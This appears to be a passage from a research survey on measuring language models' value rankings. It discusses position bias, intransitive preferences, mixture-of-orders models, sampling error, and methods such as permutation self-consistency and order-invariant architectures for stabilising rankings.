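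The effect of reasoning could also depend on how close the options are in quality. When one answer contains a mistake, reasoning can reveal it and widen the gap between the two scores, which would explain the large gains on Qwen's mathematics and code questions. When two options are equally good, there is no such difference to find, and an explanation may turn a slight preference for one position into a firm choice. This would explain the opposite results on answers and portfolios even if trained and prompted reasoning do not differ.

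The ladder study gives this idea limited support. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on ladders about saving lives and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out an order the model has already learned, and that its training data contain more disagreement about religion. But the religion category has a single ladder with 30 curves, so the rise there is only one more passing curve.

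None of these studies varied both the kind of reasoning and how close the items were in the same experiment. Qwen3-8B would suit such a test because it can answer directly, give reasons when prompted, or use a thinking mode. An experimenter could give it the sorted portfolio pairs in both orders under all three conditions and repeat each question. If thinking mode reduced position bias even on the pairs of equal value, the kind of reasoning would matter regardless of how close the items were. If it helped only on the pairs with a clear difference, thinking mode would probably make the model firmer about honesty and kindness but no less sensitive to their order.

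## Whether a model has one underlying ranking, several or none

When a model puts honesty above kindness in one run and below it in the next, it may still have a single order of values that noise sometimes hides. Most of the formulas so far assume this. The model may instead have several orders and answer from a different one each time, for example if reasons about trust lead it to one order and reasons about suffering to another. Or it may have no order at all, because it responds to each pair of values separately.

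Whether a model has one underlying ranking, several or none matters to anyone who averages many answers to get a ranking. If there is one, averaging out the noise recovers it. If there are several, the average is a compromise that may match none of them. If there is none, the procedure still returns a list, but that list doesn't reflect any underlying order.

### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

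Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. A circular triad, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, violates transitivity but does not prove that the model has no consistent rankings.

Suppose a model has three orders, ABC, BCA and CAB, and uses each for a third of its answers.

| Order in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
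| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

A beats B in two thirds of answers, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds, so the totals form a cycle even though every answer came from a consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. Psychologists apply the same idea to one person's changing choices, as in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain injuries.

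A mixture of orders can produce only fairly weak cycles. Each order can agree with at most two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. The example reaches that limit. If a model made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7, and no mixture of orders could explain its behaviour.

### Evidence for one underlying scale

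In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that language models have coherent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models could reply only "A" or "B", and they answered each question ten times in each order.

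The team did not ask about all 124,750 possible pairs. An algorithm selected about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, or utility, and σ is how much that value fluctuates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two outcomes' values into a probability. Sorting the outcomes by μ gives the ranking.

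The team tested the fit by using it to predict choices on randomly selected pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the predictions matched the model's usual choice 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads were circular, whereas random picks would produce 25%.

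Two further results suggest that the scale is more than a statistical summary. The researchers trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations while the model read about that outcome alone. These predictors performed close to chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters and were much more accurate for one with 70 billion. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

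All this is good evidence of a rough common scale, but we can learn little from it about outcomes that are ranked close together. Most random pairs from such a varied list are far apart, so a model can order nearly all of them consistently without having a settled order among the close ones. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 50 outcomes in different settings, the overall order hardly changed, but most outcomes changed position.

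Mazeika and colleagues also argue that models have learned to express indifference through position bias, by always picking the same letter. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick "A" whatever the order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but the order did not affect its choice when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. As evidence for their interpretation, they show that fitted utilities predict choices better when the answers are averaged over both orders.

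That improvement does not establish that the model learned a strategy, because ordinary position bias also mainly affects close pairs and averaging would remove it just as well. Either way, averaging is a reasonable way to find the underlying scale, but it hides how many choices depended on the layout.

Later evidence that coherence increases with capability is mixed. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. When the choice was between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that had the strongest position bias. For occupational tasks, the correlation was −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters when judging whether a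 model has an underlying order, because a strong position bias can hide one. In the ladder test of coherence, GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4.

### Evidence for several orders

Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the choices of seven open models. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

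The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two match-ups:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

In any model that gives each item one fixed score and adds independent noise of the same kind to every score, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

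Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by average win rate and measured how far each set of three fell short of the requirement. A limited number of answers will produce some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows, then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it. The real shortfall was larger than chance could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. This was still true when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so mixing different prompts is not the cause.

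In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman.

A statistically reliable shortfall can still be small. The typical shortfall beyond what chance explained ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The test is also approximate, because it uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores.

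As an alternative, the team proposes a mixture of up to five orders. Each order k has its own Bradley–Terry scores θ, and the probability that item i beats item j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

The weight πₖ is the share of answers that come from order k. For those answers, the model picks either option with equal probability a fraction αₖ of the time, and otherwise chooses according to the scores. Here σ is the logistic function.

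The researchers then calculate an effective number of orders, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), which takes the weights into account. Two orders with equal weights count as 2, but two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 |
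| Humans | 2.57 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

The human figure describes disagreement between people, because it pools the votes of many participants, each of whom may have had a single order. The largest group of votes, 59%, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another 26% favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single order resembled the largest group's, with a correlation of 0.68.

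Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", because its training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values. But the procedure also found about three orders when DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population, which doesn't depend on anyone's values. Two of these orders, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, and the order with the largest weight put it 41st. The researchers call this structured confusion rather than a plurality of values. The fitted numbers look the same in both cases, though, so several orders on a moral task could also reflect confusion about particular items.

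The exact counts are uncertain too. In simulations with known answers, the procedure worked well for up to four orders but less well for five. Five is also the most it can find, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 shows little more than that there are many orders. The researchers seem to have fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all wordings and both presentation orders, so some of the orders it found may correspond to different prompts.

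A model's choices can deviate from a single order without being a mix of several. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by about 3.3 points more than chance explains, but the mixture found only one order. Something else must cause the deviation. For example, the model may compare different features in different pairs, such as age in one and profession in another.

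The strongest support for the mixture is that it predicts choices on unseen pairs. In most combinations of model and task, it predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry order, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

### A test with seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* reaches a more negative conclusion, both about whether models have one ranking and about whether they have several. Five models chose which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

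The researchers used human ratings to sort the situations into six blocks by severity. Each block had seven situations, which make 21 pairs. Each model compared the pairs in both presentation orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. With reasoning switched off, the researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply, so one query gave the model's choice probability without repeated sampling.

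A set passed the weak test if some ranking existed in which the higher item won at least 50% of the time in every pair. The firm test required at least 90%. A set passed the mixture test if some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities. Sixty percent of the sets passed the weak test, 13% passed the firm test and 22% passed the mixture test.

The table shows how many of 12 sets passed each test. The last column shows how many of the 21 pairs changed places between a model's rankings under the two presentation orders. It is calculated from the rankings in the paper and covers the 14 blocks in which a model had a ranking under both orders.

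| Model | Weak | Firm | Mixture | Pairs reversed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 18 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

A pass rate of 60% on the weak test is far above chance. If a coin flip decided the favourite in each pair, only 0.24% of sets would form a ranking. Most of these models' choices are therefore quite structured, although only GPT-5.2 often applied its ranking firmly.

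Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the list of circular triads in 26 of 30 cases. These changes ranged from very small to very large. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept nearly the same ranking, and often only neighbouring principles changed places. The other three models almost reversed their rankings. In one block, Grok ranked physical care first under one order and second from last under the other.

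A near-perfect reversal means that the model picked the same slot in almost every pair, whichever situation was there. Position bias this strong can still produce a perfect ranking. Suppose the experimenter always lists honesty before kindness and fairness, and kindness before fairness. A model that always picks the first option will rank honesty, kindness and fairness in that order, with no cycles, and will reverse the ranking when the pairs are swapped. Passing the weak test in one presentation order is therefore poor evidence that a model has an order of values. A mistake in recording which label stood for which situation would produce the same reversal, but the team has published the probabilities, so anyone can check for this.

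When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its individual sets had. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact and warn that the shared moral hierarchy it suggests does not exist in the individual sets.

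Their warning is sound, though an exact match is a strict test when there are 5,040 possible rankings. DeepSeek and Grok each had a set that differed from the average by only one swap. The average is a reasonable summary for DeepSeek, whose rankings were fairly similar throughout, but for Grok and Gemini it combines rankings that contradict each other.

Averaging also makes the mixture test easier to pass. When opposite answers cancel out, probabilities move towards 50%. A model that chose every item 50% of the time would pass, because an even mixture of all possible rankings gives the same result. A pass can therefore mean that the model has many rankings or that it has no preferences.

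The averaged ranking may reflect how severe the examples were rather than how the models rank the principles themselves. In every block, human raters judged the examples of physical care, such as trapping cats, to be worse than the examples of loyalty, such as telling an unpatriotic joke. Ranking the seven principles by the average severity of their examples gives an order that agrees with the averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 18 of 21 pairs.

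### Why the studies reach different answers

Part of the disagreement is over what "random utility model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for a fixed score per item plus independent noise of the same kind for every item. In the study of moral principles, it covers any random utilities, including ones that rise and fall together. This broader kind is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, a result that *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) attributes to Block and Marschak in 1960. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues favour over a random utility model is therefore a random utility model in the broader sense.

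A mixture of Bradley–Terry orders should always pass the mixture test, because a single Bradley–Terry model behaves like a mixture of rankings, the coin flips are an even mixture of all rankings, and combining mixtures of rankings gives another mixture of rankings. So if a model's true choice probabilities fail the test, the formula of Chawla and colleagues cannot reproduce them exactly, however many orders it includes.

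This is consistent with Chawla and colleagues' finding that several orders predict better than one. They compared the prediction errors of their mixture with those of a single order, but did not test whether the mixture adequately described the choices.

The tests also ask for different things, as five invented sets of choices show.

| Behaviour | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak test | Strong stochastic transitivity | Mixture test |
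|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order plus equal noise | 70% | 70% | 84% | pass | pass | pass |
| Equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 33% | fail | fail | pass |
| Clear order, one doubtful pair | 95% | 95% | 60% | pass | fail | fail |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | pass | pass | pass |
| Firm cycle | 90% | 90% | 10% | fail | fail | fail |

The third row explains how a single order can pass the weak test on 60% of the moral sets even though Chawla and colleagues reject a single order almost everywhere. The weak test only checks which item wins more often, while strong stochastic transitivity also restricts by how much. The second and third rows show that passing either the weak test or the mixture test does not imply passing the other, which *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes.

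The mixture test can fail for very orderly models. Suppose a model ranks A, B and C in that order, and let q be the probability that it goes against the ranking on a given pair. Every mixture must satisfy

q(A, C) ≤ q(A, B) + q(B, C)

If the model errs 1% of the time on each of the neighbouring pairs, the mixture test allows it to err at most 2% of the time on A and C. A model that erred 5% of the time on A and C would fail, even though it would still follow its ranking at least 95% of the time on every pair. About half of the eight sets that passed the firm test failed the mixture test. For those sets, failure indicates slightly irregular probabilities rather than missing preferences.

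Mazeika and colleagues' model is harder to reject than Chawla and colleagues suggest. They class it as a model with identical noise, but it allows the utilities of some outcomes to fluctuate more than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.1. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C practically always, but A beats C only 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the average utilities form a single ranking. The 24 moral sets that failed the weak test challenge the model more directly, because no choice of averages and standard deviations can produce those failures.

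Even so, those sets come from a different kind of experiment.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues | *Do large language models rank moral values?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 very different outcomes | 50 items per task | 7 moral violations per set |
| Models | 23, including GPT-4o | 7 open models, up to 35 billion parameters | 5, including GPT-5.2 |
| Source of the choice | 20 sampled answers per pair | Sampled answers, sometimes after reasoning | Probability of the first token, without reasoning |
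| Presentation order | Averaged | Pooled, then also tested separately | Kept separate |
| Main standard | Share of unseen choices predicted | Deviation from one order beyond chance | Exact conditions on the probabilities |

Presentation order is probably the most important difference. Each moral set has a single presentation order, so any position bias remains in the data, whereas Mazeika and colleagues averaged it out. The averaged moral results do not show how much this difference matters, because they combine the two presentation orders and the six severity blocks at once. Averaging the two orders within each block would remove most of the position bias without mixing different situations. If most blocks then passed the weak test, position bias would explain much of the apparent disorder.

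The choice of items also matters. A predictor can be right about 92% of choices between outcomes as different as a mug and an asteroid impact and still be unreliable for seven offences of similar severity. Honesty, kindness and fairness are more like the seven offences, so a high score on very different outcomes is weak evidence that a model has a settled order for those three values.

Reasoning may increase the number of orders a model has. On the moral dilemmas, the two models with the most orders, DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, both reason before they answer. Reasoning that settles on a different consideration each time would produce several orders, which can't happen when the answer is read from the probability of the first token. The pattern does not hold for jokes, where Gemma 4 31B had more orders than either model.

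The results fit a rough scale that separates distant items, but choices among close items are irregular, and neither a single order nor a handful of orders fully describes them. These experiments put each pair in a separate prompt, so they cannot show whether a model ever draws a complete order and answers from it. If a model drew a ranking at random for each prompt, with all rankings equally likely, every pair would come out at 50%, just as it would with coin flips. Asking about several pairs in one conversation could distinguish the two, because a model that drew one order for the whole conversation would never produce a circular triad within it, while coin flips would make a quarter of the triads circular. But the model would also see its earlier answers, and it might avoid contradicting them even if it had no order to begin with.

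## How to measure a model's ranking and what a single answer can show

Chance, presentation order, wording, format and written reasons can each change a model's ranking, and a single list does not show which of them affected it. An experimenter can separate their effects by repeating the original question to see how much the ranking varies by chance, then changing one other factor at a time and comparing the results with those runs.

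### A step-by-step procedure

| Step | What the experimenter does | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the question | Writes down the prompt, items, model version, settings and measure of agreement before the first run | Picking whichever version gave the most striking result |
| Repeat it unchanged | Runs the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation | Mistaking chance for the effect of a later change |
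| Shuffle the items | Lists the items in a new random order each time | A ranking that depends on one presentation order |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the question in several ways that keep its meaning | A ranking that depends on one phrase |
| Change the format | Collects ratings and pairwise choices as well as lists | A ranking that exists in only one format |
| Add and remove reasons | Runs answer-only, answer-first and reasons-first prompts | A ranking that appears only with reasons, or only without them |
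| Report the spread | Publishes the result of each version next to the average | An average that hides disagreement |

The shuffling should continue in every later step. A new wording can change a model's position bias, and if a paraphrase test keeps the list in a fixed order, that change could look like a new preference.

Even with few runs, random orders seem to work as well as rotating the list so that each item takes each position equally often. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts on a scale and varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. After ten gradings per text, they found no reliable difference between rotated and random orders in 10 of 12 comparisons with human grades. The order of the scores also affected the ratings, and rearranging the scale changed which candidate scored highest for 15%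 to 41% of prompts.

Paraphrases need checking before use. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each question in a chatbot test, and used a checker to remove any that changed the meaning. A judge model then compared the answers of 20 chatbots under every version. They ranked the chatbots using only the versions that produced the fewest circular preferences. With GPT-5 as the judge, the ranking's distance from a public leaderboard (0 for the same order, 1 for the reverse) was 0.056 with this filter, 0.068 without it, and 0.121 when they resampled only the original questions.

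The filter is risky for rankings of values, which have no leaderboard to check against. The wording with the fewest contradictions may also change the question, as "put first" did in the study by Blumer and colleagues. It is safer to keep every paraphrase that passes the check on meaning and show how much the results differ. Blumer and colleagues plot how often a preference prevailed under each of their 50 wordings. If the plot extends to both sides of 50%, some wordings reverse the preference.

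The next table gives invented results for 100 runs of each version. In the top row, honesty always comes first in the question.

| Version | Honesty above kindness | Honesty above loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, repeated | 71% | 97% |
| Items shuffled | 54% | 95% |
| Five paraphrases, shuffled | 48% | 96% |
| Pairwise choices, both orders | 52% | 98% |
| Reasons first, shuffled | 31% | 94% |

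Honesty ranks above loyalty in every version. It ranks above kindness 71% of the time when it is listed first but 54% when the list is shuffled, so its lead comes largely from its position. When the model writes reasons first, it ranks kindness above honesty 69% of the time. The average of the five rows doesn't show this preference, because at 51% it looks like indifference between the two.

### How many runs are enough

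If honesty beats kindness in a share p of n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When results split almost evenly, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 runs, 10 for 100 runs, and 5 for 400 runs. The margin for the difference between two versions is larger, at about 31 points for 20 runs each and 14 for 100 runs each. The 17-point drop from 71% to 54% in the table is therefore larger than chance would usually produce, but the 6-point drop from 54% to 48% is not.

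Unanimous answers also leave some doubt. If honesty wins ten runs out of ten, its true win rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Twenty wins out of twenty raise that lower limit to 86%.

The formula assumes independent runs. At temperature zero, 100 repeats of one prompt are nearly copies of each other and say little more than a single run. Even at higher temperatures, they only describe that one prompt. Suppose an experimenter uses m wordings with n runs of each. The variance of the overall average is

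V(wording) / m + V(chance) / (mn)

If results vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of 50 points, the average of 100 runs of one wording has a standard error of about 11 points. With ten runs of each of ten wordings, the standard error is about 6 points, and with one run of each of 100 wordings it is about 5. Using many wordings therefore gives the best estimate of the average, but with only one run of each, you can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance rather than wording.

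*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses how to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and repeats of each prompt to measure a model's consistency on yes-or-no questions. The analysis favours making both numbers roughly proportional to the square root of the total. With 400 calls, that could mean running 20 prompts 20 times each.

Asking the model to state a probability for each option takes fewer queries than sampling its answers repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) has models give probabilities for a set of travel destinations in one reply, because repeated sampling was infeasible at the scale of the study. A model that states 60% for one option may not choose it 60% of the time, so a researcher who wants to know what users will receive still has to ask the question repeatedly.

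Pokharel and colleagues check a whole ranking built from pairs by collecting two independent sets of comparisons from the same model, building a ranking from each, and computing Kendall's tau between the two rankings. In their data, tau rose with the number of items even though the proportion of circular triads hardly changed. A high tau for a list of 30 items therefore doesn't mean that tau will be as high for a list of five.

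### Permutation self-consistency

Shuffling produces many rankings, and most readers want one. In *Found in the Middle* (2023), Tang and colleagues introduced a way to combine them, called permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the items and leave the instructions unchanged.
2. Ask the model for a ranking, and repeat with new shuffles (20 in the paper).
3. Return the order that is closest to all the answers.

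Closeness here means Kendall distance, the number of pairs that appear in opposite order in two rankings. A smaller distance means a higher tau. The method chooses the order with the smallest total distance to the answers.

Suppose three shuffles produce the answers ABC, BAC and ACB. Three items have six possible orders.

| Candidate order | Distance to ABC | Distance to BAC | Distance to ACB | Total |
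|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ACB | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| BCA | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| CAB | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| CBA | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

ABC has the smallest total, so the method returns ABC. It also matches the majority on every pair, since A beats B in two of the three answers, B beats C in two, and A beats C in all three. But the three answers agree poorly, with an average tau of only 0.11. The combined ranking doesn't show whether the answers behind it were nearly unanimous or widely scattered, so an experimenter should publish the average tau next to it.

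Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders. Finding the closest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list, though good exact and approximate algorithms exist. For five values, a computer can try all 120 orders.

On the tasks with a known answer, combining the rankings from 20 shuffles of the input list raised GPT-4's tau from 0.84 to 0.90 for arithmetic and from 0.90 to 0.92 for alphabetical order. Mistral-7B, a small model, improved more, from 0.35 to 0.53 for arithmetic and from 0.55 to 0.74 for alphabetical order. Raising the temperature made little difference to the quality of the combined rankings. Five shuffles gave about 67% of the improvement from 20, and additional shuffles helped much less after the first five to ten.

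Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that each answer puts some of the items in the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. A bias that persists however the items are shuffled, such as one toward items with longer descriptions, violates this assumption, and more shuffles will not remove it. When the items are values, there is no true ranking, so the method estimates only the model's typical order over all presentation orders, which is still useful.

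### What later tests found about shuffling

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining judgments from different presentation orders helps more than repeating one order, which might also help by averaging out chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each picked the most factually reliable of four answers to 300 questions. Combining seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude's from 86.3% to 89.7%, although Claude's gain could be due to chance. Repeating the original order seven times gave no dependable gain. The main results needed 21 calls per question, because Huang and colleagues ran the seven orders three times. They warn that errors under different orders tend to coincide, so seven orders provide less information than seven independent judges would.

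Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, had three models grade search results in groups and averaged the grades over as many as 15 calls. The best rankings from averaged grades beat those from shuffled and combined lists. Group size also mattered when GPT-4o graded legal passages. After 15 shuffled calls, its grades scored 36% on a measure of how well they picked out relevant passages when each prompt contained 30 passages, and 29% when each contained 90.

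A few shuffles can show that a model's rankings depend on presentation order, but not which rankings are unreliable. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had two 7-billion-parameter models rank lists of 20 recommendations, each presented in eight orders. Disagreement between two of the orders barely predicted which lists would vary under four new ones, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28. When the comparison set included the original two orders, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because the same measurements were on both sides of the comparison. Experimenters who use a few shuffles to identify stable rankings should therefore check those rankings with new shuffles.

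Du also found that combining four orders brought the balance of popular and niche items near the top closer to a relevance-based target for film recommendations, but moved it further away on the other dataset. Chawla and colleagues found signs that some models answer from several different orders when ranking values, so a combined ranking may match none of them.

Only a vote over every presentation order guarantees the same result however the items are shuffled, but longer lists soon have too many orders for this to be practical. *Set-LLM* (2025) notes that a vote over rotations needs far fewer prompts, only ten for ten items, but may still give different answers for different starting orders.

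### Training that penalises disagreement between orders

Shuffling repeats its cost with every question. Frohmann and colleagues, who measure order dependence as the share of pairs that a reshuffle reverses, instead train the model to depend less on order. During training, the model scores the same documents in two different orders. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = mean (s₁ − y)² + λ × mean [(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²] / 2

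Here s₁ and s₂ are a document's scores under the two orders, s̄ is their average, y is a target score from a teacher model, and the means are over the documents. The weight λ sets how heavily disagreement between the two scores counts. In the second term, a document that scores 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in the other contributes 0.01 to the mean, while scores of 0.64 and 0.62 contribute only 0.0001. Without the first term, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every document the same score.

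The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 18 collections of search results. The overlap column compares the documents that pass a cutoff under different orders.

| Version of the model | Pairs reversed by a reshuffle | Overlap of kept documents | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 0.44 | 0.370 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 18% | 0.71 | 0.465 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21% | 0.66 | 0.449 |
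| Order-consistency training | 8% | 0.84 | 0.459 |

After this training, a single run kept a more stable set of documents than an average over ten runs of the untrained model. It also led to more stable answers from a second model that read the top documents. The ten-run average was slightly better at choosing which pair of responses to use for training another model.

The training reduces order dependence but does not remove it, and near-ties can still swap. The improvement did not extend to renamed labels, so a model trained this way may still change its ranking when "[1]" becomes "[A]". The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders who study Claude or GPT do not have. The training could also change the ranking of values it is meant to stabilize, so even a model's owner could not assume that the result describes the original model.

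*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's choices more consistent when the options are reordered. For questions with four options, it measures consistency as the share of the 24 possible orders in which the model gives its most common answer. A model that always chose the first option listed would score 25%, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders.

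### Designs that are blind to order

A model can also be built so that the order in which items are presented cannot affect its scores. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes such a design, InvariRank, which makes two changes to a standard language model. It blocks attention between the items, so the model processes each one using only the instructions, the user's history and the item itself. It also gives every item the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the instructions and history.

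The team trained two models with this design and compared them with the same models after ordinary training. Each model ranked lists of 25 films or books, and tau measures how closely its rankings agreed across shuffles.

| Model and items | Tau, ordinary | Tau, order-blind | nDCG@10, ordinary | nDCG@10, order-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, films | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3B, books | 0.776 | 0.983 | 0.411 | 0.387 |
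| Mistral 7B, films | 0.877 | 0.994 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.741 | 0.985 | 0.462 | 0.417 |

A tau of 0.988 means that a reshuffle reverses about two of the 300 pairs in a list. In principle the design should reverse none, and these reversals may come from rounding. Most of the improvement came from blocking attention between items, which on its own gave the Llama model a tau of 0.919 on films. Shared position numbers alone gave 0.539, about the same as the untrained model.

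The tradeoff is that the model can't compare items, and Bito and colleagues suggest this may lose useful information. The model in effect rates each item separately and sorts the ratings, so the ranking can't reflect that two values on a list overlap, or that one matters less because another is present. Bito and colleagues tested only lists of 25 items from two recommendation datasets.

An experimenter also cannot simply add such a design to an existing model. When Frohmann and colleagues applied a related order-blind mechanism to Qwen3-4B without retraining, ranking quality on one collection fell by 0.122 and order dependence increased.

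### How two published rankings deal with order and wording

In the data behind its values dashboard, the Center for AI Safety lists a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes when the two names swap places. Such a tie can arise by chance, without position bias or indifference. With one run per order, a model that picks the same person 80% of the time in either order would still change its choice on 32% of such pairs. The Center also lists refusals as ties in the data but leaves them out when it computes the scores.

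The Bradley–Terry model has no separate outcome for ties. One common solution gives each side half a win. Another is the Davidson model, which Huang and colleagues describe in their study of paraphrases. For items with weights w_A and w_B,

P(tie) = ν√(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + ν√(w_A w_B))

where a larger ν makes ties more common. With weights of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, A wins 57% of the time, B wins 14%, and 29% are ties. The closer the two weights are, the more often the model predicts a tie.

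The dashboard varies the wording by asking four questions about people, three about companies and two about countries. These are different questions more than paraphrases, since a model could reasonably care most about one person but trust another more. The Center publishes each person's rank under each question, so readers can see how much the ranks vary as well as the overall order. Scores use the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of match-ups and a lead of 10 points means winning only 51%, so two names 10 points apart are practically tied, whatever their ranks.

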